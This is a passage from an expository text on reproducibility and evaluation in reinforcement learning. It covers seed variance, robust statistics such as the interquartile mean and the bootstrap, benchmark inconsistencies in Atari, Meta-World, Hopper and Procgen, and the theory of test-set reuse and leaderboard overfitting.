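If seeds matter this much, a group needs to know how many runs are enough. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied this question on Atari 100k, which allows an agent only 100,000 steps of practice, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five runs. Researchers usually rescaled each score so that 0 matched random play and 1 matched an average human's score, averaged the runs for each game, and reported the median of the 26 averages.

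Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a group with less computing power might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published figures were far too high or too low. DER was probably better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. A group needed about 25 runs to reliably detect an improvement of 25%, and about 100 to detect one of 10%. Few groups have the computing power for this, since even five runs per game on the full-length Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics chip.

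One apparent advance came from a difference in scoring rather than from chance. The CURL paper reported its algorithm's highest score during training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored another algorithm, DER, in the same way as CURL, its score was far higher than CURL's published result.

They recommend three statistical tools for groups that can afford only a few runs. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Here is an invented example with four games and two runs:

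| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 3.0 | 6.2 |

The ordinary mean of the eight scores is 1.5, which suggests the agent is better than a human, but it is worse than a human in three of the four games. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the two lowest scores (0.1 and 0.3) and the two highest (3.0 and 6.2) and averages the other four, which gives 0.6.

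The second tool, the *stratified bootstrap*, estimates how much that 0.6 might change with new runs. For each game, a program draws two scores at random from the two available, allowing repeats, so game B might yield 0.4 and 0.4. It computes the IQM of the eight drawn scores, then repeats this thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In this example, game A always supplies the two lowest scores and game D the two highest, so only B and C affect the IQM. The two draws for B average 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Those for C average 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with the same chances. The IQM lies halfway between the two averages, so its lowest possible value is 0.45 and its highest is 0.75. Each has a 1/16 chance, or 6.25%. A 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 0.45 to 0.75. We therefore couldn't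 say with confidence that a rival agent with an IQM of 0.7 was better.

In practice, two runs per game are too few. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were reliable from about ten runs and too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data to give narrow intervals than methods that assume a particular distribution shape. The IQM also hides some failures. In the example, it would still be 0.6 if the agent had scored zero in both runs of game A. The third tool, the *performance profile*, reveals such failures with a curve that shows what share of all the runs scored above each level. Those two zeros would appear as a quarter of the runs doing no better than random play.

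Agarwal and colleagues then rechecked claims on other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their developers claimed to have beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game, where 50% would mean that either method was equally likely to win. One had a 40–50% chance.

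Some researchers have tried to remove the randomness instead of measuring it. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines the sources of randomness one by one so that a run can be repeated exactly. This helps a group looking for a bug. But Agarwal and colleagues object that fixing the seeds does not show whether an algorithm would do well with other seeds, and that the chosen seeds may favor some algorithms.

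### Several problems called Atari

Extra runs do not help if two groups are unknowingly working on different tasks. Castro shows how easily this happens with Atari. Researchers access the games through the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs them in an emulator of the original console. Most use it through a library such as Gymnasium, Dopamine, CleanRL or Stable-Baselines3. These libraries add *wrappers*, layers of code that change what passes between the game and the agent.

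One common wrapper controls frame skipping. With a frame skip of 4, the emulator repeats each action for four frames, so in a game that draws 60 frames a second the agent makes 15 decisions a second. The software then combines the last two of the four frames into one picture, usually by keeping the higher of the two values for each pixel. The environment's creators originally used a frame skip of 5, and the developers of DQN changed it to 4.

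Another wrapper controls frame stacking, which gives the agent several recent pictures together. A single picture of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. With the usual stack of four, the agent sees about a quarter of a second of play. Castro trained DQN on five games with different amounts of skipping and stacking, using five seeds for each, and found that both could change the scores a lot.

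By default, the libraries agree on these two settings but differ on what happens when the agent loses a life. In Dopamine and Gymnasium the episode continues until the game is over, while in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 it ends immediately. Suppose the agent loses its first life when the future rewards from its remaining lives have an expected value of 40. With a discount of 0.99 and no reward on that step, the training target is 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. Ending the episode therefore teaches the agent to treat a lost life like the end of the game. Castro found that this option alone had a large effect on DQN's scores.

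Other options have similar effects. The environment can offer all 18 joystick actions in every game or only the ones that do something, which in Phoenix leaves eight. It can make actions "sticky", so that the previous action sometimes repeats regardless of what the agent chooses. Researchers have trained agents for anywhere from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and the ranking of algorithms can depend on the training length and the choice of games. Castro tested the wrapper settings on only one algorithm, so they might matter less for others. Still, two papers that report DQN scores on Breakout may describe quite different experiments, and Castro recommends that researchers list every such setting and the version of the library.

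### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

The Atari differences are at least visible in each library's code, but Meta-World changed while keeping the same name. The benchmark has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or putting an object in a given place. Researchers train one agent on 10 of the tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50) and report its average success rate.

The designers first wrote a reward function for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, an agent could maximise this reward and still rarely succeed. The developers later wrote a largely new reward function for each task. They wanted PPO to solve every task within 20 million steps and rewards to be similar in size across tasks. In the pick-and-place task, the old rewards (V1) reached about 1,200 per step, while the new ones (V2) have a maximum of 10.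 The new rewards overwrote the old ones, and nobody documented the change.

The change in Meta-World's rewards from V1 to V2 was easy to miss because rewards guide the training, but papers report success rates. A success rate of 72% after training with V1 looks directly comparable to one of 89% after training with V2. A 2024 paper that introduced a method called MOORE made this comparison. It listed MOORE beside two older methods, Soft Modularization and PaCo, but the Soft Modularization result came from V1 and the other two from V2.

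In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) reran the methods with both sets of rewards, using their own implementations, the settings from the paper that introduced each method, and ten seeds. They tested each trained agent in 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position, and reported interquartile means, as Agarwal and colleagues advise. The table shows the success rates in per cent, with the published figures as reported in the MOORE paper.

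| Tasks and source of the figure | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published figures, MOORE leads SM by 17 points on MT10. When both methods train with the V2 rewards, SM leads by about two points, too small a gap to show which is better. The change of rewards alone raises SM's score by 13.5 points. The V1 results for PaCo and MOORE are less informative, because their settings came from papers that used V2.

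The result for MT50 is less certain, because McLean and colleagues give two figures for their own MOORE run. The table above has 65.3, level with SM, but a table in their appendix has 72.0, which would put MOORE about six points ahead of SM. They also give two published MT10 scores for PaCo, 85.4 and 71.6. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison of MOORE and SM on MT10.

They attribute the effect to the size of the rewards. An agent that learns many tasks at once has to estimate future reward in all of them, which is harder when one task gives rewards hundreds of times larger than another. In their runs, the errors in these estimates were much smaller with V2, and all the multi-task methods did better. The choice of rewards made no statistically significant difference to MAML, a method for adapting quickly to new tasks that estimates future reward in another way.

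McLean and colleagues could not replicate the published success rates of a fourth method, PCGrad, which were 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50. Their reruns gave 70.5% and 45.8%. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists, which would make this explanation very hard to check.

Their new release of Meta-World lets users choose between the two old sets of rewards and does not add a third. The mix-up probably would not have happened if the version number had changed with the rewards, as Gym's rules required. They also blame the habit of copying scores from earlier papers and advise researchers to run the older methods themselves.

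Castro co-authored both this study and the one by Agarwal and colleagues, so the three studies are not fully independent. However, both teams released their code, and Agarwal and colleagues also released all their individual runs, so other researchers can check the results.

### Storing the environment with the data

The problem is harder in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded experience and acts in the environment only when researchers test it. The test environment is supposed to match the one that produced the recordings, but nothing in the recordings shows whether it does. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, name three changes that are each enough to make scores incomparable:

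- **A different time limit.** A robot that earns 3 points per step gets 3,000 if the episode lasts 1,000 steps and 1,500 if it lasts 500.
- **A missing wrapper.** If a wrapper rescaled the sensor readings during recording and is absent during testing, the policy receives numbers unlike any that it learned from.
- **A different version of the simulator.** Physics software calculates motion in small numerical steps, so the same policy can move a robot differently in two versions.

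Minari, which the Farama Foundation maintains alongside Gymnasium, is a library for sharing recorded experience. It can store a full specification of the environment with each dataset, including the time limit and any wrappers, and users can rebuild the environment with a single command. It also stores the seed of every episode. The creator of a dataset can list the required software versions, and Minari checks them against what the user has installed. If the test environment is meant to differ from the one used for recording, the dataset can hold a second specification.

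The recordings in D4RL, the most widely used offline benchmark, were made with versions of Gym and the MuJoCo simulator's interface that nobody maintains any more, and its creators did not store the generation settings. Younis and colleagues regenerated the tasks with current software and trained six standard algorithms on them. Some scores closely matched the older ones, such as 87.7 for an algorithm called IQL on one maze task, against 87.5 before. Two other algorithms scored higher than before on mazes that a four-legged robot has to navigate. Younis and colleagues had expected some differences because the maze software and the recorded routes were new.

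Regenerating a benchmark can also change what a score means. Minari has a separate set of recordings for robots such as HalfCheetah. As in D4RL, a score of 100 means matching an expert agent, but Minari's HalfCheetah expert earns 1.34 times as much reward as D4RL's, so an agent needs about a third more reward to score 100.

Younis and colleagues report the best score during training, averaged over three seeds, and warn that this is optimistic and not comparable with final scores in other papers. They also acknowledge that Minari depends on what a dataset's creator chooses to record, and that it cannot make a simulator repeatable if the simulator behaves randomly.

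### What shared code and logs have achieved

Researchers could find all these problems because the tasks were shared and much of the code was public. Henderson and colleagues could compare three TRPO programs because all three were available and ran on the same robots. Agarwal and colleagues could recheck many claims about control tasks because the original researchers sent them the results of individual runs.

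Standardisation has also produced successful replications. When McLean and colleagues ran their own implementation of SM on the same task, with the original paper's rewards, they got 71.4% on MT10 and 60.6% on MT50, within half a point of the published 71.8% and 61.0%.

Common libraries of example implementations give groups a shared starting point, and Open RL Benchmark keeps full records of runs made with them. For runs made with CleanRL, a single command prints all the instructions another group needs to repeat them exactly. This addresses the hidden differences in code and settings that Henderson and colleagues found.

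Huang and colleagues want researchers to reuse the collection's logged runs instead of repeating old experiments, whereas McLean and colleagues want them to rerun the older methods. Their advice differs because the material available for reuse differs. The Meta-World papers copied a success rate with no record of the rewards behind it. With a logged run, a researcher can check that the run used the same task before comparing anything with it.

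Logs can also reveal differences that a table of final scores would hide. The Cleanba paper compares its program for training agents on several chips at once with an older method, IMPALA. The raw results of the earlier work were not available, so the paper reports new IMPALA runs, which were added to the collection. With identical settings, one existing implementation of IMPALA learned quite differently on different hardware, while Cleanba's learning curves stayed much the same.

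Most published learning curves are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues examined a selection of influential papers and found that the shaded band around a curve could mean the standard deviation, half of it, the full range of the runs or a 95% interval. Several papers did not say which, or had no band at all. Huang and colleagues' own collection of runs has inconsistencies too. The libraries that contribute to it use different names for the same measurement and evaluate agents in different ways, and the collection does not track changes to its runs over time.

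## Does a result carry over to variants of the same problem?

Getting the same score by running the same code on the same version of an environment doesn't show whether a method works on a slightly different task, such as the same game with new levels. Researchers have to test it on such variants. A method can fail on a variant because the agent memorised the situations it was trained on, or because the researcher kept adjusting the learning algorithm until it suited one task.

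### A learner that starts with the solution

In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. Researchers have studied the task so long that they know the best policy. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2009) describes a hypothetical "learning algorithm" that follows this policy from the first episode and never changes. Nothing could beat it on Mountain Car, so the usual scoring would rate it an excellent learner, although it cannot learn. The top entry in Gym's Mountain Car table, listed with "0" episodes, was a real program of this kind.

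Overfitting usually comes from tuning on a single task, the practice that worried Gym's designers. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, limited data leaves researchers somewhat unsure what the test will contain. In reinforcement learning, they can usually run the test simulator itself without limit, so they have little doubt by the time of the test. Whiteson and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, call the result *environment overfitting*, in which an algorithm is so specialised to the environment used for scoring that it does badly on others its designer intended it for.

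Whether a method is overfitted depends on what its designer meant it to do. A helicopter controller that can hover only in the exact wind of the test is overfitted. Its inability to play backgammon doesn't count as overfitting, because nobody meant it to do that.

Their remedy is to score an algorithm on many environments drawn at random from a stated distribution. They replace the single environment with a pair G = (Θ, μ), where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of drawing each one. They first developed the idea for a 2008 reinforcement learning competition. In the helicopter task, the wind differed from trial to trial and the agent had to adapt to it in flight. Choosing G also makes the researcher's claim explicit by specifying the range of winds in which the controller should work.

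The method has an open and a secret version. In the open version, the designer knows G and may practise on as many samples from it as they like, but the evaluator draws fresh environments for the test, so tuning to any one environment is useless. However, G may be only a rough guess at real conditions, and a designer can tune to that guess. In the secret version, the designer receives a fixed set of environments for tuning, and a neutral third party keeps G hidden and runs the test. This protects better against overfitting, but only while G stays secret. Whiteson and colleagues therefore recommend the secret version for competitions and the open version for comparing algorithms over several years.

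Whiteson and colleagues tried the open version on *tile coding*, a technique that divides the range of each observed number into cells and learns a value for each cell. The designer normally has to specify the range, but they wrote a version that widens it whenever the agent observes a number outside it. This is no use on a single environment, where the designer can look up the range. They therefore generated random variants of Mountain Car and two other small tasks by rescaling, shifting and distorting the observations and adding noise to the movements.

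Whiteson and colleagues compared the adaptive agent with a baseline, whose fixed range was wide enough for every variant, and with a "cheater" that was given the exact range each time. For each type of agent and each task, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 tuning environments, then ran the best one on 100 new environments. The adaptive agent did significantly better than the baseline on all three tasks and about as well as the cheater. They admit that they designed the variants to favour it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tile coding, but it shows that testing on many environments can reveal a useful ability that testing on one would miss.

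Scores from several environments are hard to combine because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Mountain Car gives −1 per step but could just as well give −1,000, which would let it dominate any average. Whiteson and colleagues suggest also counting how often one agent beats another on the same environment. When they mixed all three tasks, the adaptive agent with the highest average was significantly worse by this count than an adaptive agent with different settings.

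### Levels the agent has not seen

When a program generates a video game's levels, researchers can easily draw environments from a distribution, since each seed gives a different level. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a game of this kind in which a character runs from left to right past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on unseen levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for two neural network designs, a small one that was common in Atari research and a deeper one called IMPALA.

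| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they had trained on but only two-thirds of the new ones. With 500 training levels, their scores differed by 1.3 points on the training levels and by almost ten on new ones. Scoring agents only on the levels they had trained on would have hidden most of that difference. In a maze game, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was still about 12 points with 16,000 training levels.

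Cobbe and colleagues also found that standard methods for reducing overfitting in image classification, such as covering random patches of the image during training, improved scores on new levels. Reinforcement learning researchers had seldom used these methods, presumably because they don't visibly improve scores when the training and test levels are the same.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) independently found the same problem, using mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes of three kinds. In every case, the best agents earned the maximum reward on their training mazes, but they earned less on new mazes when they had trained on fewer mazes or when the mazes were harder. Agents trained on ten mazes did badly on new mazes of all three kinds.

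In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the training rewards. Each object in a training maze had up to a 50% chance of switching from good to bad or the reverse, and it kept its new value whenever the agent returned to that maze. At 50%, an object's appearance doesn't predict its value, so an agent can do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on few mazes still earned close to the maximum reward, so a high training score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything that applies to other mazes.

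*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen, whose levels also come from a program. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost all the games and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels to imitate Atari, where the agent starts from the same place every time. An agent moved to the next level when it completed one and returned to the first when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

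Some findings from Atari did not carry over to Procgen. The small network from Atari research learned almost nothing. Rainbow, one of the strongest Atari algorithms, learned nothing substantial with its usual settings and became competitive only after Cobbe and colleagues changed how it collected and averaged its experience. Even then, PPO was more consistent across the games, although Rainbow did much better in several.

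Testing on unseen levels has since become routine in work with Procgen. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference that used the benchmark to measure generalisation. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows what it calls common practice, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on the full range.

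Procgen uses Whiteson's open version of the method and has the same weakness. Anyone can generate as many test levels as they like, so researchers can still tune their algorithms to the generator. The new levels also follow the same rules as the old ones, so a good score shows that an agent has learned a game rather than particular levels of it, but not that the agent could cope if the rules changed.

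### Sticky actions

Atari games do not generate new levels, and the original console had no source of randomness, so the same button presses at the same moments lead to the same results. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the sequences of actions it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. An earlier study reported that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

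Their solution was *sticky actions*, the Atari option that randomly repeats the previous action, set to a 25% chance on every frame. On average, a new action starts a third of a frame late. When the agent chooses a new action every four frames, the chance that an action never starts is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. An agent that watches the screen can easily adjust to these delays, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong.

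The table shows average scores after 50 million frames, without and with sticky actions. Sarsa is an older learning algorithm, used here with a hand-designed description of the screen.

| Game | Brute, without | Brute, with | Sarsa, without | Sarsa, with | DQN, without | DQN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
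| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute fell from first place to last, while DQN lost at most 11% and Sarsa up to a fifth. Making the agent wait a random number of frames at the start of each game is simpler but doesn't work as well. Machado and colleagues note that everything after the random start is still predictable and that methods like the Brute continue to score well.

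Sticky actions catch an agent that replays button presses, but an agent that has memorised a maze can still find its way after one unwanted step. Zhang and colleagues tried sticky actions and random starting positions in their mazes, both during training and as a test afterwards, and neither reliably prevented or revealed overfitting. The Procgen paper similarly criticises such measures as superficial because the agent still meets nearly identical situations over and over. In CoinRun, however, occasionally replacing the agent's choice with a random action during training improved scores on new levels more than any of the remedies from image classification. Randomness during training can evidently help an agent generalise, but a good score in a slightly randomised game does not prove that the agent generalises.

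Researchers now often use sticky actions on Atari, as in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but Cobbe and colleagues left them out of the Atari runs in their Procgen paper.

### Two versions of a one-legged robot

New levels and sticky actions are small changes that researchers make on purpose, but variants also arise when two organisations each build a version of the same task. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) studies two versions of Hopper, the one-legged robot that Henderson and colleagues also used. One is from OpenAI Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the same physics simulator, and papers treat both as tests of walking robots.

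The versions differ in three ways:

- **Body.** The DeepMind robot has an extra segment in its torso, and so an extra joint to control.
- **Reward.** Gym pays a bonus for staying upright and another for moving forward, and deducts a little for using a lot of force. DeepMind's reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, so an episode of 1,000 steps can earn at most 1,000.
- **Falling over.** Gym ends the episode when the robot falls. In DeepMind's version the episode continues, and a robot that has toppled over earns nothing unless it gets up again.

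Voelcker and colleagues tested four algorithms, all originally published with results on the Gym version. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is *model-free*, which means it learns a policy directly from experience. MBPO and ALM are *model-based*, which means they also learn to predict how the environment will respond and use the predictions in training. DIAYN learns without any reward from the task. For the first three, Voelcker and colleagues compared average returns over 30 seeds, far more than in most of the studies that Henderson and Agarwal criticised, so large differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

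On Gym's Hopper, SAC solved the task, and the two model-based algorithms matched or beat it. On DeepMind's Hopper, SAC struggled and the model-based algorithms earned no reward. The two versions would therefore lead a researcher to choose different algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where the ranking of models has stayed much the same on new test images.

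Gym's rule of ending an episode when the agent falls seemed the most likely cause. An algorithm developed on Gym starts over after every fall, but on DeepMind's version it may spend most of an episode on the ground, collecting useless experience. Voelcker and colleagues tested this by running Gym's Hopper without early termination. MBPO did much worse, but SAC and ALM got about the same returns as before. So early termination may explain part of MBPO's failure, but it cannot explain ALM's.

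TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on DeepMind's Hopper even though episodes do not end early there, so the cause is not a general weakness of model-based learning either. Voelcker and colleagues relied on its published results instead of running it, because adapting its code to Gym might have taken substantial changes. TD-MPC2 does well only in relative terms, since they put the best recent scores on DeepMind's Hopper at roughly 500 out of 1,000.

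DIAYN rewards a robot for behaving in ways that a second network can tell apart. Its creators reported that the Gym robot learned a variety of lively movements, or "skills". When Voelcker and colleagues ran DIAYN on DeepMind's version of the environment, the robot learned to fall into a different pose for each skill and stay there. Motionless poses are easy to tell apart, so they earn the reward. Gym ends the episode when the robot falls, which had ruled out most such poses, so the lively movements depended on that rule as well as on the algorithm. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because Voelcker and colleagues used their own version of DIAYN and based the comparison on pictures of the robot.

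The variants are different tasks, with different bodies and rewards, so their results may well differ. Voelcker and colleagues argue that this still matters, because hardly anyone cares about Hopper for its own sake. Researchers use it as a stand-in for a wider class of problems, and a finding that does not carry over from one simulated hopping robot to another is weak evidence about legged robots in general.

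A more serious concern is that Voelcker and colleagues used each algorithm's original settings, which its developers had chosen for Gym, on every version. They tried some moderate tuning of MBPO and ALM on DeepMind's Hopper without success, but a longer search might have found settings that worked. Even so, either algorithm would have failed on DeepMind's Hopper if used as published.

### Which tasks go into the average

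Researchers often report an average over many tasks, which should depend less on the quirks of any one task but can still depend on which tasks they choose. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN, on different subsets of Atari games. Which algorithm ranked higher changed with the choice of games, even with five seeds per game and the interquartile mean that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. This matters because many groups save computing time by testing on only some of the games, and they choose different ones.

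One response, by Aitchison and colleagues, is a standard set of five or ten games chosen statistically so that results on them predict results on all the games. Castro prefers to look at each game separately, because an average hides which kinds of games an algorithm is good at. Castro also wants researchers to tune on one set of games and compare algorithms on another. The creators of the Atari environment recommended this from the start, and Machado and colleagues repeated the advice, but Castro finds that the practice has become less common.

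Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured the effect of task choice on a much larger scale. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 of the datasets of recorded experience in Minari's format, using nearly a million GPU hours. Half of the datasets cover robots and navigation, and half cover Atari games. They tried about 200 combinations of settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset, so when an algorithm does worse than another, weak tuning is less likely to be the reason than in most comparisons.

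An algorithm called ACT came first on the 57 robot and navigation datasets together. Omi and colleagues then drew thousands of random subsets to see what a smaller benchmark would have shown. With 10 datasets, an algorithm other than ACT won on both of their summary measures in 24.7% of the subsets. With 20 datasets this fell to 15.5%, and with 25 to about 10%. Published benchmarks in this field often have between 10 and 30 datasets. A group that wanted a particular winner could search for a subset that favored it. For each of three algorithms, Omi and colleagues found a benchmark of 10 to 12 datasets on which it clearly came first.

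The rankings also depended on who or what had made the recordings. Omi and colleagues sorted the datasets by source, such as human operators, hand-written control programs and agents trained by reinforcement learning, and ranked the algorithms separately for each. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of algorithms that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ averaged about 0.17 between sources, so two rankings agreed on roughly 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average was only slightly higher, about 0.26, for random groups of datasets of the same sizes. So part of the disagreement comes from having few datasets in each group, and the rest from the source of the data.

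### Settings that carry over

The same training runs also provide the best evidence that some results do transfer. Omi and colleagues tested whether settings that worked well for an algorithm on some tasks would also work well on tasks not used to choose them. For each of six algorithms, they pooled the best 10% of runs from each training environment. They set the defaults to the median of each numerical setting and the most common choice for every other setting, then tested them on 25 held-out environments, in five groups of five.

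The table gives the interquartile mean score on those environments. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches the average return in the recordings.

| Settings | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Defaults in a standard software library | 0.47 |
| Defaults derived from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on the environment itself | 0.93 |

The derived defaults gave half the benefit of full tuning without any trial runs on the new environment. Omi and colleagues explain that a setting usually has a broad range of good values, and that these ranges overlap from one environment to the next. Depending on the algorithm, 61% to 83% of the derived values fell within the good range for an unseen environment, compared with 33% to 63% of the library's own defaults and 52% to 63% of values picked at random. For at least one algorithm, the library defaults were therefore worse than random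 choices, so some of the improvement reflects a poor starting point.

The training recipe carried over here, but the agents learned each new task from scratch, using recordings of that task. All the environments came from one collection. The algorithms also learned offline, so the result may not hold for agents that learn by acting. The result does not contradict the Hopper study, because the half of the benefit that did not carry over could easily change which algorithm wins. Omi and colleagues found that tuning often changes the winner. On 49 datasets, the IQL algorithm overtook BCQ once both had been tuned thoroughly.

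The best algorithm for a new task is at least partly predictable. Omi and colleagues trained a statistical model to recommend three of the ten algorithms based on features of a dataset, such as the source of the recordings and the length of the episodes. They tested it on families of environments excluded from its training. The three recommendations included the best algorithm for 63.2% of the datasets, compared with 47.4% for always choosing the three algorithms with the best overall average and an expected 30% for three random picks.

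## Why should reusing a test set mislead, in theory?

Omi and colleagues tested their default settings on environments they had not used to choose those settings. Most benchmarks for image classifiers and language models lack that separation. Groups measure one method after another on the same test items, often for years, and design each new method knowing how earlier ones scored. Statisticians can calculate how misleading the later scores might become, and have found ways of reporting scores that limit this effect.

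### Models fixed in advance

The standard error, used earlier for sampling error, is an approximation. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a firm guarantee for a model that the developers settled on before anyone drew the test items. As before, R̂(f) is the error rate of model f on n test items and R(f) is its error rate on the whole population. For any margin ε,

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

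To prove the bound, let D = R̂(f) − R(f) and let λ be any positive number. D exceeds ε exactly when exp(λnD) exceeds exp(λnε). The probability that a positive quantity exceeds a given level is at most its average divided by that level, so the probability that D exceeds ε is at most E[exp(λnD)] / exp(λnε). Because the items are independent, E[exp(λnD)] is a product of n factors, one per item. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), because the penalty on an item lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument applies to errors in the other direction, which gives the factor of 2.

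For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

With 10,000 items, Hoeffding's margin is √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The earlier calculation gave 0.6 points for a model with 90% accuracy. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it has to hold for any accuracy.

To cover k models at once, statisticians add the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is then at most 2k · exp(−2nε²), and the margin becomes

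ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n).

With 10,000 test items, the bound on the error in measured accuracy is 2.3 points for a thousand models and 3.0 points for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of models only through the logarithm. One test set can therefore serve a great many models, provided that the developers choose them all in advance.

### Models chosen after seeing scores

Hoeffding's proof does not hold if the developers used scores on the same items to design the model, because the model's errors on those items are no longer independent draws. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same mistake in ordinary statistics, where an analyst looks at the data to select promising variables, then runs a standard significance test on a model that contains only those. The test does not account for the discarded variables, so it overstates the evidence.

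The union bound still applies if it covers every model that a developer might submit, but that list grows very quickly. A test with 10,000 items has 10,001 possible scores, so a developer with a fixed strategy has up to 10,001 possible second models, one for each score the first might get. There are up to 10,001² possible third models, and after 400 submissions the next could be any of up to 10,001⁴⁰⁰. The union bound over that list gives a margin of 43 points, which is too wide to be useful.

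A well-known example shows that the danger is real. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and its leaderboard gives every submission its exact score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject does the following:

1. Submit 400 sets of random answers. Their scores scatter around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Reverse every answer in each set that scored below 50%, so that a set with 49.6% now gets 50.4%. The 400 sets now average about 50.4%.
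3. On each question, take the answer that most of the 400 sets give, and submit the result.

Each set now has a 50.4% chance of being right on any one question, so about 201.6 of the 400 sets are right on average. The count has a standard deviation of 10, so the right answer wins the vote on about 56% of the questions. If the submissions also covered new questions that the leaderboard did not score, the final submission would get 50% of those right, because a set's luck on the first 10,000 questions does not carry over to them.

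The answers in the first 400 submissions did not depend on any score. Only the last submission's did, and its score is off by 6 points, while the union bound for 401 fixed submissions allows an error of 2.2 points. The error is roughly a third of √(k/n), so 1,600 random submissions would produce a final score of about 62.5%.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) analysed a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. Rounding the scores prevents it only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle rounded contest scores to five decimal places. Its main defences were a limit on how often people could submit and a separate set of items for the final ranking.

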